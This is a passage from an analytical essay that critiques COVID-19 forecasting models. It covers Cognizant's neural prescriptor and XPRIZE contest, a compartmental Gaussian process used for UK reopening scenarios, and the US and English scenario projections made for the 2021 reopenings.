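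### Italy on 18 May 2020

The paper compares four prescriptors for Italy, with forecasts starting on 18 May.

| Policy | Predicted cases | Grey band |
|---|---|---|
| All restrictions at the highest level | Fall quickly | Narrow |
| Most restrictions lifted, schools and workplaces still restricted | Fall slightly more slowly | Narrow |
| Workplaces also fully open | Start to climb | Widens dramatically |
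| All restrictions lifted at once | Explode | Widens dramatically |

Miikkulainen and colleagues attribute the widening to a lack of data. When they made the forecasts, few countries had reached the stage of lifting most restrictions after a peak. They advise readers to take the model's suggestions for this stage as "indicative only" and expect the confidence estimates to become more reliable with more data. The project's web page, Cognizant's *Optimizing COVID-19 Interventions*, calls the system a proof of concept and warns that it cannot yet reliably establish that a given country can safely lift a given restriction on a given date.

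The team deserves credit for these clear warnings. Italy did not lift all eight restrictions that day, so later case counts cannot confirm or refute the forecast, but the method behind the bands can still be examined.

### How much uncertainty the bands contain

The bands show only the middle half of the rollouts, so even if the model were perfect, the outcome would fall outside them half the time. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 2.9 times as wide as this middle half. The difference is larger when cases multiply. If the middle half runs from half the central prediction to double it, the 95% interval runs from about one seventh of that prediction to seven and a half times it. The team also rescaled the width of the bands in the Italian plots to match the forecasts, so readers cannot take the numbers directly from the plots.

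The paper reports 92.9% coverage for RIO's 95% intervals, which is close to the target but was measured under favourable conditions. From the 30 most affected countries, the team selected the 17 whose growth ratios the model predicted most accurately. They removed days on which the ratio exceeded two, along with ten early days for each country. They then tested on 14 randomly chosen days from each country and trained on the rest. Of the 238 test days, 221 fell inside their intervals.

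Random selection makes the test easy because most test days fall between training days. Each day's growth ratio depends on eight days of case counts, seven of which it shares with the next day's ratio. The 21-day inputs for consecutive days also overlap almost completely. RIO therefore had to fill gaps in a series that was mostly in its training data. The average error in this test was 0.034, compared with 0.510 for the next-day predictions in the May test, although a few days with erratic reporting probably account for much of the larger figure. The test days also came from the same policy regimes as the training days, in roughly the same proportions. The 92.9% coverage on these days doesn't show what coverage would be after a reopening, and it applies to predictions one day ahead, not 90 or 180.

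Another problem is that the rollouts draw a new random error for each simulated day, and independent errors largely cancel. If the daily error in the logarithm of the growth ratio is 0.03, about the size of the average error above, one standard deviation over 90 days changes the final number of cases by a factor of exp(0.03 × √90), or about 1.3, when the errors are independent. The factor is exp(0.03 × 90), or about 15, when the error is the same every day.

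Cognizant's rollouts probably fall between these two cases, because each random ratio becomes an input for the next 21 days. A high draw therefore raises predictions for a while afterward. The table shows a simplified version in which a fixed share of each day's deviation carries over into the next day's prediction.

| Error over 90 days | Factor for one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Independent each day | 1.3 |
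| Half of each deviation carries over | 1.8 |
| Four fifths carries over | 3.9 |
| The same error every day | 15 |

After a reopening, the main error is likely to be of the last kind, as the Gaussian process itself implies. Consecutive days under one policy have nearly identical inputs, so the kernel value between them is high and their expected errors are almost the same. Independent draws discard that information. The team could have kept it by drawing one complete error function for each rollout and adding fresh noise each day. IHME had used a single random number for each simulated future, which is the opposite extreme.

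### Sparse data or predicted growth?

There are two possible reasons why the band widens in the Italian example. RIO may have assigned more uncertainty to the growth ratio once restrictions ended, as Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest. But predicted growth also widens the band, as the earlier comparison of a growing and a shrinking epidemic showed.

The Italian plots show daily cases, which mix the two effects. The bands are narrow for policies under which predicted cases fall and wide for those under which they rise. Compounding alone would produce this pattern. The paper also notes that the bands are often lopsided, because there is more variance in how an epidemic can spread than in how it can be contained. Compounding explains this as well, since cases can grow a hundredfold but cannot fall below zero.

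RIO's standard deviation for the daily ratio would separate the two. If it stayed the same when restrictions ended, the dramatic widening would reflect only the prediction that cases would explode, whereas a doubling would mean that the lack of data had also increased RIO's estimate of uncertainty. RIO's design makes some increase likely, at least in the first weeks, but the plots do not show how large it was.

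### A memory of three weeks

The network also receives only the last 21 days of restrictions as input, a limitation that more training days alone cannot remove. Suppose one country has never imposed any restrictions, and another lifted all its restrictions three weeks ago after a two-month lockdown. For both, Aₙ consists of 21 days of zeros in all eight categories, so g has the same value. If their recent growth ratios are also the same, the network predicts the same ratio for both.

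But the two populations may behave very differently. People in the second country have lived through a lockdown and perhaps a wave of deaths. They may wear masks and avoid crowds, or they may be tired of caution. The model has no input for any of this, nor for the current number of cases, since it receives ratios rather than counts. Only the correction for immunity reflects the longer past, and in spring 2020 that correction was tiny. The network can therefore barely distinguish loose restrictions after a peak from loose restrictions at the start of an epidemic.

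The same gap affects the uncertainty estimates. RIO measures similarity using the internal states of the same two networks, so it cannot distinguish situations that the networks represent in the same way. In the first three weeks after lifting, RIO can respond to the unusual mixture of strict and loose days in the restriction inputs. Growth ratios that are low despite loose restrictions are also unusual. But once all the restriction inputs in the window are zero and the predicted ratios have risen, the new days resemble those of February and March. The model's uncertainty about the daily ratio may then shrink, although nobody has yet observed how people behave after restrictions are lifted.

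A short calculation shows where such a forecast ends up. If restrictions stay constant for long enough and the growth ratio settles at a value R*, this value must satisfy:

R* = (1 − g(A)) × h(R*, …, R*)

The equation does not include the country or the date. If it has a single stable solution, every country with the same restrictions ends up at the same growth ratio, regardless of its history.

Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, who won a later contest based on the model, observed this in *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*. They report that the same set of restrictions led to the same predicted ratio in every region and period, provided that it lasted for about 21 days. They call this the "synchronization principle" and used it to search for good policies more quickly. It would be hard to believe as a claim about real epidemics, because it rules out lasting differences in behaviour.

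Miikkulainen and colleagues found a case where identical rules had different effects. They used the model to predict Italy's cases under lockdown from 16 March 2020, when Italy was in fact under lockdown, and the prediction was far below the actual number. The paper suggests that Italians may not yet have followed the rules closely, or that an older population was more susceptible. The model had learned the effect of lockdown from 20 countries, mostly at a later stage, and applied it to a population that behaved differently under the same rules. After a reopening, the model will predict too many cases if people remain cautious, and too few if they are less careful than before the lockdown.

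A longer window would help the network recognise a country that has been through a lockdown. But by May 2020 most countries had only two or three months of data, so a 60-day window would have left few training examples per country. The network would also have needed data from countries that had reopened long enough ago to learn from.

### Does a wide band mean a dangerous policy?

Miikkulainen and colleagues explain that the widening of the Italian bands reflects a lack of data, then add that it can be taken to suggest that policies with minimal restrictions are "fragile" and leave a country vulnerable to further waves. But a lack of training data would widen the bands even if reopening were perfectly safe, so the widening is not evidence that reopening is dangerous.

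The best reply is that uncertainty about growth raises the expected number of cases. Suppose that a country has 1,000 new cases a day and that, after lifting, growth ratios of 0.99 and 1.03 are equally likely. After 60 days, it would have about 550 daily cases at the lower ratio and 5,900 at the higher, or 3,200 on average. If the ratio were known to be 1.01, the midpoint, it would have about 1,800. The average is higher under uncertainty because cases can fall only to zero but have much more room to rise. A government that fears overwhelmed hospitals therefore has reason to be cautious even if its best estimate of growth is moderate.

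The part of the widening due to compounding supports the word "fragile" more directly. A small change in behaviour makes a large difference to case numbers within weeks when an epidemic is growing, but little difference when it is shrinking quickly. This sensitivity is a property of the epidemic and would remain even if the model had perfect data.

So the inference is partly right, but for a different reason from the paper's. It also depends on the central prediction of rapid growth, which rests on data from before the lockdowns. If caution had kept the actual ratio well below one after lifting, a small change in behaviour would not have caused a new wave. The argument from ignorance also applies to any unfamiliar policy, including opening workplaces in alternate weeks, which the paper recommends considering and calls an unusual solution. A government can reduce its ignorance about growth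 by lifting one restriction and waiting several weeks, but not if it keeps every restriction because the band is wide.

### The XPRIZE contest and tests on later data

Amir Banifatemi of XPRIZE, which runs contests with large cash prizes, saw the website and thought it would make a good challenge, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Can Computer Models Select the Best Public Health Interventions for COVID-19?* The $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge, sponsored by Cognizant, began in November 2020. In the first phase, teams submitted predictors by 22 December, and the organisers compared the forecasts with new cases in more than 200 countries and regions over the following three weeks. XPRIZE's *Pandemic Response Challenge* lists 48 finalists from 17 countries.

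In the second phase, the finalists submitted prescriptors. Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise* that the organisers could not try these policies in the real world, so they scored them with a predictor. This was an updated version of Cognizant's own model, with 12 restrictions and public-health measures. The scores therefore measured how well a policy performed according to that model, including its assumptions about lifting restrictions. Meyerson and colleagues later combined the 169 submitted prescriptors and evolved them further, using the same predictor to score the results. They acknowledge that its errors can compound over time when a government applies such policies, and recommend adding measures of uncertainty.

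The contest produced comparisons with actual cases. Lozano and colleagues, who shared first prize with a team from Slovenia, trained their own predictor and Cognizant's on data from March to 17 December 2020. Their own predictor used separate networks for different groups of regions.

| Average error, cases per 100,000 people | 3 weeks | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizant's predictor | 157.92 | 935.34 |
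| Lozano and colleagues' predictor | 126.33 | 803.59 |

The errors apparently accumulate over the forecast period, so the larger figures for 180 days partly reflect its length. The improvement over Cognizant's predictor was 20% at three weeks and 14% at 180 days. Lozano and colleagues also gave forecasts to the regional government of Valencia during the winter wave of 2020–21 and describe them as very accurate. However, the published errors are averages over all 236 countries and regions, with no separate figures for places that were lifting restrictions. They also concern single predictions, so they do not measure coverage.

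Another contest team, Zehtabian, Khodadadeh and colleagues (2021), tested whether more data would solve the problem. In *Predicting infections in the Covid-19 pandemic*, they retrained Cognizant's network and three of their own designs. In one experiment they trained on data from January to July 2020 and predicted August to December. In the other they trained on all of 2020 and predicted January to April 2021. Many countries had eased their first lockdowns by July 2020, so these networks were trained on far more examples of lifting than Cognizant's original was.

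Zehtabian and colleagues conclude that accuracy over several months was "still very low", and that models which predict well over days and weeks can diverge widely over months. Newer network designs brought only gradual improvement. Adding a simple compartmental model helped to prevent runaway errors, presumably because it limits what the network can predict when its own output is its input for months. The networks received the restrictions that governments actually adopted in the test period, so wrong guesses about policy do not explain the low accuracy. But behaviour, testing and the virus also changed, and the experiments do not show how much of the error came from the lifting of restrictions.

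### Omicron and the end of the system

Cognizant kept the website running and retrained the model almost daily. In a set of slides, *Evolving Neural Networks for Decision AI*, Miikkulainen (2026) says the model predicted the Delta surges in India in March 2021 and in other countries that July, often two weeks in advance, but missed the Omicron surge of December 2021 because "it happened everywhere at once".

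The whole approach depended on regions reaching the same stage of the epidemic at different times. In the original paper, the model was meant to "front-run" the epidemic by learning from regions that were ahead. When a new variant reaches every country within weeks, no region is far enough ahead to learn from. The same was true of the first reopenings, when many European countries and US states eased restrictions within a few weeks of each other.

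According to Cognizant's *AI-based Intervention Recommendations for COVID-19*, the model at first predicted growth ratios because data were scarce. On 10 October 2021, two months before the Omicron surge, the team used the much larger body of data then available to switch to predicting cases per 100,000 people. The model's accuracy after that date is therefore weak evidence about the model of May 2020. The input was still the past three weeks of cases and restrictions, but the forecasts shown on the site now covered 90 days rather than 180. Vaccination and new variants were not separate inputs, so they could influence the predictions only through recent case counts.

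The grey bands continued to show the middle half of the rollouts. The daily updates ended on 1 January 2023, when Oxford stopped updating its data for most countries and regions.

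## Borrowing evidence from other countries: the compartmental Gaussian process

In early May 2020 hardly any country had data on deaths after a lockdown ended, but governments had differed widely in what they closed and when. A forecaster could therefore try to estimate the effect of loose rules in one country from deaths in another that had kept them. In *When and How to Lift the Lockdown* (2020), Qian, Alaa and van der Schaar built a model to do this and used it to compare reopening plans for the UK.

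Cognizant's predictor also learned from many countries, but it assumed that a given restriction has the same effect in every country, whereas Qian and colleagues let the effect vary by country. They trained their model on daily deaths in 170 countries from 22 January to 8 May 2020. They used deaths rather than cases because testing differed so much between countries.

### A shared layer and a national layer

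The model stacks two Gaussian processes. All countries share the upper one. Its inputs are 35 features of a country, such as population density, life expectancy and health spending, and nine policy indicators for the day. The indicators cover the eight kinds of restriction that Cognizant used, plus public information campaigns, and each is either on or off. The outputs are the parameters of an SEIR model for that country, including the contact rate β:

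β = 2 × β̄ × sigmoid(f(X, p))

X is the country's features, p is its policy, and f is the unknown function that the upper process learns. The reference value β̄ comes from early data on Wuhan. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1, so β lies between zero and twice the Wuhan value.

The lower process describes deaths in a single country over time. It starts from the death curve that the SEIR equations give for these parameters, then adjusts it towards the recorded deaths. This correction fades further from the last recorded day. A two-week forecast can therefore draw on the country's recent deaths, while a projection three months ahead depends mainly on the contact rate from the upper process.

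To produce an interval, the program draws many sets of parameters and computes the deaths that follow from each. The contact rate β depends only on the country and the policy, so a single draw of β applies to every day under that policy. An error in β therefore persists through a simulated future, unlike the daily errors in Cognizant's rollouts.

### From Sweden to Norway

Qian and colleagues illustrate the borrowing with Scandinavia. In their first version, *When to Lift the Lockdown* (2020), they call it a natural experiment that Sweden's stringency score rose slowly to about 60 out of 100 while its neighbours' scores reached 80 to 90. To predict deaths in Norway under Swedish rules, they give the upper process Norway's features with Sweden's policy indicators. Norway resembles Sweden on most features, so the process returns a contact rate close to Sweden's. The SEIR equations then apply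 that rate to Norway's population.

The result is right only if nothing outside the inputs influences both a government's choice of policy and the number of deaths. Van der Schaar's slides, *A nationally-implemented AI solution for Covid-19*, list this assumption as "No unobserved confounders". It is a strong assumption because, for example, a government that spots its outbreak early may close schools sooner and also have fewer deaths for other reasons. The model also lacked up-to-date figures on travel within and between countries, which Qian and colleagues could not obtain consistently.

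The same indicators must also correspond to the same behaviour in both countries. In *The lockdown effect*, Born, Dietrich and Müller (2021) found that Swedes voluntarily restrained themselves to a substantial degree, although they reduced their movements less than they would have under a lockdown. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, also describe Sweden as relying more on voluntary measures. Swedish data therefore show the effect of light rules on an already cautious population. If Norwegians had been less cautious under the same rules, the borrowed contact rate would have been too low.

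Norway never adopted Swedish rules, so nobody can check the prediction directly. *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care* addresses a similar question with regression, and estimates that Norway would have had 152% more intensive-care patients at the peak without its lockdown. But it also uses Sweden to estimate what would have happened, so agreement between the two methods would not be independent evidence that Swedish data can predict Norwegian outcomes.

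Qian and colleagues could test whether foreign data improved ordinary forecasts. Their appendix compares the full model with versions trained on one country alone. The table gives the size of the error in total deaths over roughly two weeks from 25 April.

| Country | Trained on that country only | Trained on all countries |
|---|---|---|
| France | 5,246 | 485 |
| UK | 1,755 | 761 |
| Sweden | 301 | 7 |
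| Norway | 45 | 12 |
| India | 241 | 420 |
| Russia | 229 | 307 |
| Egypt | 25 | 93 |

Pooling helped a great deal in western Europe and made the forecasts worse in India, Russia and Egypt. This pattern would make sense if the data included more countries similar to those in western Europe than to the other three, though the countries were also at different stages of their epidemics. A reviewer whose comments NeurIPS (2020) published alongside *When and How to Lift the Lockdown* suggested that the gains may instead arise because a model with so many inputs overfits when it learns from a single country. If so, we can learn little from the comparison about the value of pooling.

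Even a successful transfer would not fully cover reopening. Sweden had light rules throughout its first wave, so it never came out of a lockdown. Its data extend the training data to cover loose restrictions alongside many deaths, but include no population that has just spent two months at home.

### What the model does with an unfamiliar policy

The upper process measures the resemblance between two combinations of country and policy by ρ = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²), where d is the distance between them and ℓ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. Suppose that only one precedent is relevant and the data determine its value f₁ exactly. The prediction for a new combination is then:

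- mean = m + ρ × (f₁ − m)
- variance = s² × (1 − ρ²)

The constant m is the same for every country and policy, and the prior variance s² measures the uncertainty before any data. The table uses invented values, with m = 0, s = 1, and f₁ = 1 for a precedent with loose rules. Contact rates are multiples of the Wuhan reference.

| Resemblance to the precedent (ρ) | Central contact rate | 95% interval |
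|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.44 | 1.17 to 1.65 |
| 0.7 | 1.34 | 0.66 to 1.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 0.34 to 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 to 1.75 |

The interval widens as the precedent becomes less relevant. With no relevant precedent, the process returns to its constant mean and full prior variance, and the interval stops widening. If the Wuhan value corresponded to a reproduction number of 2.5, the interval in the last row would run from about 0.6 to 4.4, so a government could not tell from it whether the epidemic would die out or grow rapidly.

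The width of that final interval has little to do with how uncertain reopening really is. With s = 0.5 instead of 1, the interval would run from 0.55 to 1.45 times the reference, or from 1.4 to 3.6 as a reproduction number, and growth would look almost certain. Qian and colleagues chose the constant mean, the form of the kernel and the cap at twice the Wuhan value. They fitted the remaining quantities to deaths up to 8 May, when the data contained almost nothing on what follows the lifting of restrictions. A wide interval from this model indicates that precedents are missing, but its limits come mostly from these choices.

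The central prediction also falls, from 1.44 to 1.00 in the table, as the loose policy becomes less familiar, simply because the process reverts to an average. Unlike Cognizant's network, the upper process does not fix the direction of a restriction's effect, so it could forecast a lower contact rate for a sufficiently unusual policy than for a stricter one that many countries had tried.

Nine on-off indicators allow 512 combinations, and a gradual reopening may pass through several that no similar country has used. But a complete reopening switches all the indicators off, as they were in every country at the start of 2020, and leaves the country's features unchanged. The upper process therefore treats the UK without restrictions in June as the same case as the UK without restrictions in February. Because this precedent is at distance zero, the process does not return to its prior. The SEIR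 equations track how many people have become immune, but the inputs to the upper process, like those of Cognizant's network, don't show that there was a lockdown. The safeguard of returning to the prior therefore works for unusual combinations of restrictions but may fail for a complete reopening.

### Two weeks of deaths after the US peak

Qian and colleagues compared their forecasts for the United States with those of other groups on three dates, the last of which was 25 April, after the peak. The table shows several models' errors in cumulative deaths over the next 14 days.

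| Model | 14-day error |
|---|---|
| MIT-DELPHI, an SEIR model | +549 |
| Compartmental Gaussian process, all countries | +611 |
| Compartmental Gaussian process, US data only | −881 |
| YYG, an independently developed SEIR model | −1,458 |
| CDC ensemble of 16 models | −5,091 |
| IHME | −9,999 |
| Plain SEIR model | −21,314 |

The signs of the errors may be reversed, so their sizes are safer to compare. Under the paper's formula, a negative error means that a model predicted too many deaths, but IHME was still using its death curve, which was predicting too few. The model's error was much smaller than those of IHME and the ensemble, and slightly larger than MIT-DELPHI's. It did less well on 11 April, during the peak, when its 14-day error was 4,518, compared with 3,161 for a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the first version of the paper, which used a simpler model and a different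 test, IHME's error for the United States was less than half that of the team's model.

The test shows that the model could follow a plateau under lockdown, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts reopening. The data ended with the 14-day test period on 8 May, and most of the people who died in that fortnight had caught the virus before 25 April, so a model whose predictions about lifting restrictions were entirely wrong could have scored just as well. Born and colleagues found that even the effect of a lockdown takes three to four weeks to appear.

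### Three futures for the UK

The reopening scenarios run from 8 May into September. The model predicted that daily deaths would level off at around 200 if the UK followed the government's announced plan. If the lockdown stayed in place, they would fall below 100 in August, saving 6,215 lives compared with the plan. A complete reopening in June would lead to a second peak in August and September, with "substantial uncertainty" about its size. The first version, from 13 May, had predicted about 200 more deaths a day after an abrupt end to the lockdown than under the gradual plan.

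The paper shows its intervals only as shading around the curves, in a figure whose scale mark stands for 1,000 deaths, so a reader cannot tell whether the projection of 200 deaths a day came with a range of 150 to 250 or of 20 to 600. As in Cognizant's Italian forecasts, compounding alone could also account for much of the uncertainty about the second peak.

Qian and colleagues' version of 3 June specifies a Matérn kernel for the upper process, while the final paper specifies a radial basis function, which treats distant cases differently. Yet both versions report 6,215 lives saved, so either the team did not rerun the scenarios or one of the descriptions is wrong.

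### What the reviewers asked for

The reviewers liked the design but had doubts about the evaluation. One called the use of cumulative deaths "flawed". In the reviewer's example, true deaths on four days are 10, 10, 80 and 20, and models train on the first three. One model fits 10, 10 and 30 and predicts 30 for the fourth day. Another fits 10, 10 and 70 and predicts 45. The first model is closer on the fourth day, but its cumulative error is 40 and the second model's is 15, because the total includes the training days.

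Another reviewer asked for a test of the intervals' calibration and objected that the paper drew conclusions from projections several months ahead, although its forecasts had been tested only up to two weeks ahead. The comparison with rival groups may also have been unfair, because those groups had published their forecasts in real time, while Qian and colleagues used death counts as they stood on 8 May, after any corrections.

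In reply, the team also reported errors in daily deaths, forecasts over 30 days and the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome (lower is better). By daily error, the model was the best of those compared in six of nine countries at both 14 and 30 days. YYG was better for the United States at both horizons. The new figures do not fully match the old ones. YYG's average daily error of 50 deaths could add up to at most 700 over 14 days, but its cumulative error in the earlier table is 1,458. The first reviewer suspected that errors were carried over from before the forecast, which might explain the difference.

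The added results for the UK are the most relevant to the scenarios, and they are discouraging.

| UK daily deaths | Average error, 14 days | Average error, 30 days | Probability score, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmental Gaussian process | 58 | 231 | 0.291 |
| IHME | 288 | 259 | 0.156 |
| YYG | 178 | 140 | 0.176 |

The model was by far the most accurate of the three at 14 days. At 30 days, its average error had quadrupled to 231 deaths a day, more than the 200 a day it projected for the summer, and its probability score was the worst of the three. Because its accuracy fell so much between two and four weeks, the model is a poor basis for a four-month forecast.

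The appendix shows that data corrections made by 8 May left most countries' totals for 25 April unchanged. The US total changed by 456 deaths, which is under 1% but more than the difference of 270 between the model's US errors with and without foreign data. Neither the paper nor the appendix reports coverage, meaning how often the true values fell within the predicted intervals. A good probability score does not establish good coverage, because the score depends on the accuracy of the central predictions as well as on the intervals. The additions still satisfied the reviewers, who raised their scores for the paper, according to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews.

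### Deaths in the summer of 2020

No published study appears to have compared the scenarios with what happened. A later review, *Computational models predicting the early development of the COVID-19 pandemic in Sweden*, notes that few systematic evaluations of models from the early pandemic exist. The team turned the model into a public tool for governments, the Policy Impact Predictor, and later added a recurrent neural network to handle weather and mobility. The van der Schaar Lab's account of the tool, on its page *COVID-19*, mentions no check of the UK projections.

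The government reopened in stages that summer, broadly as it had announced, which allows a rough check of the projection. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2020) counted 162 deaths involving COVID-19 registered in the UK in the week to 7 August, or about 23 a day, and 110 in the week to 28 August, or about 16 a day. The projected 200 a day was roughly nine to thirteen times too high. Differences in counting cannot explain the gap, since the government's own series, *Number of coronavirus deaths and cases* (2020), shows 20 deaths for 11 August.

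If people stayed careful after reopening and the model treated the country as if it were back in February, that could explain part of the error, but not all of it. Even with the lockdown still in place, the model projected that deaths would not fall below 100 a day until August. They were far lower by the start of that month, although the country had largely reopened. The model had probably also underestimated how fast deaths would decline under the restrictions, the opposite of the mistake in IHME's curve.

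## Projections for the 2021 reopenings in the United States and England

In spring 2021, the United States and England began to lift restrictions while still vaccinating their populations. The modellers who advised both governments relied mainly on compartmental models. Such a model can represent a reopening as a rise in the contact rate, but the modeller has to supply the new value.

The published evaluations do not compare these models with a purely learned forecaster on the same scenarios, so the evidence is only indirect. Modellers in 2021 also had a year more data than those in May 2020, including data from a first reopening in summer 2020. If their projections were better, the type of model may not be the only reason.

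### Four scenarios for the American spring

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, founded in December 2020, asks several teams to project the same scenarios and combines their results. *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths* (Borchering, Viboud and colleagues, 2021) reports a round that used data up to 27 March 2021, when states were relaxing restrictions and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading. Six teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths up to September under four scenarios, which paired two levels of vaccination with two levels of relaxation.

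| | Optimistic version | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| First doses of the two-dose vaccines per month | 50 million | 45 million |
| Maximum share vaccinated in each group | 90% | 75% |
| Protection against symptoms after two doses | 95% | 85% |
| Reduction in the March level of restrictions and caution by September | 50% | 80% |

For the last row, each team estimated how much mandates and cautious behaviour together were reducing transmission in March, then lowered that effect in a straight line from April. All the scenarios assumed that Alpha was 50% more transmissible than earlier variants and that no further variant would matter.

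In every scenario, cases rose to a peak in May and fell sharply by July. Weekly deaths peaked at 7,000 to 11,100, depending on the scenario. The published range of 5,382 to 15,677 covered only the middle half of the projections. The faster relaxation led to more cases and deaths, especially when vaccination was low.

The spring wave was smaller than projected. April figures were at the low end of the projections, and national cases, admissions and deaths were already stable or falling when the paper appeared on 14 May. Then the Delta variant spread, and cases rose in the summer, although the projections showed them falling. Two of the six models projected a late-summer resurgence under low vaccination, but this appeared only as a kink in the combined curve, which was the median of the six.

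The projections were too pessimistic about May and too optimistic about August. The August error arose mainly because none of the scenarios included Delta. The May error is harder to explain. Borchering and colleagues attribute it to the rapid vaccine rollout, but the teams had also guessed how quickly people would drop their precautions, and nobody independently measured how quickly they did.

The hub first included Delta in its sixth and seventh rounds, in summer 2021. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* describes a round with nine models and data up to 3 July. The projections correctly warned of a resurgence but missed its timing and size, even though the assumed range for Delta's transmissibility contained most later estimates. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic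 response*, suggest several reasons: vaccine protection waned unexpectedly fast, Delta differed from earlier variants in severity and in the time between successive infections, and people changed their behaviour during the lull of early summer. They do not estimate how much each contributed.

### Separating wrong scenarios from wrong models

A scenario projection can fail because its assumptions did not come true or because the model would have been wrong even if they had. Howerton and colleagues tried to separate the two for the 14 rounds that the hub published between February 2021 and November 2022. They scored projections only in what they call plausible scenario-weeks, which they selected in two steps:

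- They dropped all weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated reached 50% of US infections. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
- For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario with data on vaccination and on the properties of the variants, and kept the closest one. If two scenarios were equally close, they kept both and gave them equal weight.

The method discards half of the projection for spring 2021, because the Delta variant made the scenarios implausible after 13 of the 26 weeks. The projection comes from the hub's fourth round, whose dates match those of the round that Borchering and colleagues describe. Howerton and colleagues conclude that the round's projections showed an "overly long and large wave" even within the first 13 weeks. Actual vaccination lay between the two assumed levels in only three of those weeks, so even the closest scenario often differed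 substantially from actual conditions.

They could not check the assumptions about restrictions at all, because they had no suitable data on how far restrictions and caution had declined. For the fourth round they therefore kept two scenarios, presumably the slower and faster relaxation at the same level of vaccination. So the method can't show whether the teams were wrong about how fast people would relax or about its effect on transmission.

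The table gives coverage for all rounds and places together.

| 95% intervals for | Combined projection | Typical single model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 79% | 40% |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% |

About one outcome in five fell outside the combined intervals, four times as many as there should have been, so the paper's abstract is generous in describing coverage as "near target levels". For a typical single model, more than half of outcomes fell outside, even though the test excluded the weeks in which an unforeseen variant made the scenarios irrelevant. Evidently, models with a compartmental structure can still be overconfident.

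Much of the improvement from combining models came from the hub's method of combining them. Suppose one model gives an interval of 100 to 200 admissions and another gives 400 to 500. Averaging the endpoints produces an interval of 250 to 350, which neither model considers likely. The hub's later method removes the most extreme values and then averages the probabilities, which would give an interval of roughly 100 to 500 and so include the disagreement between the teams as uncertainty. Borchering and colleagues had used the median of the teams' values, which removes much of this disagreement.

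For hospital admissions, the combined projection had an interval score 39% better than a naive model that assumed no change from current levels. It scored 41% worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those used more recent data for most of the period. The projection was weaker at predicting the direction of change. It correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling in 43% of cases, against 33% for random guessing, and it predicted only 24% of the increases, which are what a government most needs to know about before it reopens.

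The scenarios closest to reality should have produced the most accurate projections, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the projection was sometimes "right" for the wrong reasons, as Howerton and colleagues put it. Their coverage figures also average over all periods, including the Omicron wave, when behaviour was relatively stable and the projections did unusually well, so they do not isolate coverage after restrictions ended.

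### England's roadmap and its waiting periods

England lifted its third lockdown in stages. Schools reopened on 8 March 2021, small groups could meet outdoors from 29 March, and shops and outdoor hospitality reopened on 12 April (Step 2). Indoor hospitality followed on 17 May (Step 3). Step 4, the end of legal limits on social contact, was due on 21 June at the earliest. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England* lists the four tests the government applied before each step. They required that vaccination be going well, that the vaccines prevent hospitalisation, that the health service not be at risk of being overwhelmed, and that new variants not have changed the assessment.

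Three groups, at the University of Warwick, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), projected the effects of most steps. A committee of modellers, SPI-M-O, reviewed and summarised their results for the government's scientific advisers.

The staged reopening let modellers observe the effects of one relaxation before projecting the next. Five weeks separated Step 2 from Step 3, and the plan left five more before Step 4, but delays took up much of each interval. Infections take time to show up in hospital data, and SPI-M-O's estimates of the reproduction number reflected the situation two to three weeks earlier. The results then had to pass through two committees before the government announced a decision, which took effect a week later.

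Five weeks was too short a time to learn much about the effect of Step 3. Warwick's projections of 8 June used data up to 4 June, only 18 days after the step, and Delta was becoming dominant in the same weeks. A 20% rise in risky contacts combined with a variant 40% more transmissible raises transmission by 68% (1.2 × 1.4 = 1.68). A variant 68% more transmissible with no change in contacts has the same effect, so the two cannot be distinguished from the total number of infections.

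The modellers could partly separate them by comparing variants. Alpha and Delta were spreading in the same population under the same rules, so the growth of Delta relative to Alpha does not depend much on how many contacts people have. A common laboratory test detected one gene in Delta but not in Alpha, so it quickly showed each variant's share. Warwick estimated Delta's advantage at 56% in June, with an interval of 34% to 81%, and later at 67% (44% to 95%). However, these estimates combined the effects of faster spread and weaker vaccine protection.

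On 9 June, SPI-M-O (2021) advised that lifting the remaining restrictions on 21 June would cause a large resurgence, which could be smaller or larger than the previous waves. It added that even a short delay would reduce admissions substantially. The government postponed Step 4 by four weeks. By the time of the next projections, the data extended to 46 days after Step 3, and SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) describes what the groups had learned:

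- A survey of social contacts showed that adults had hardly increased them since mid-May.
- The first estimates of how well vaccines prevented hospital admission with Delta were close to the optimistic assumptions of June.
- About four million more vaccinations had taken place between 21 June and 5 July.

Warwick measured caution on a scale from 1 (strict lockdown) to 0 (behaviour before the pandemic). The team had assumed that caution would fall to about 0.5 at Step 3, but now estimated it at 0.75 to 0.8. With the new estimate, a sudden drop to 0.13 on 19 July led to a projected peak of 2,540 admissions a day, compared with 1,420 under the old assumption. This is probably because caution in June had left more people uninfected, so more could catch the virus once contacts increased.

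The same model estimated that the peak would have been 4,170 if Step 4 had gone ahead on 21 June. By this estimate, the delay reduced the peak by 39%. Imperial College London's *England’s COVID-19 roadmap successful in balancing transmission and immunity* later put the reduction at about two thirds, from a peak of more than 3,400 a day. Both figures compare one model run with another, because Step 4 did not go ahead in June.

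### Three sets of projections for 19 July

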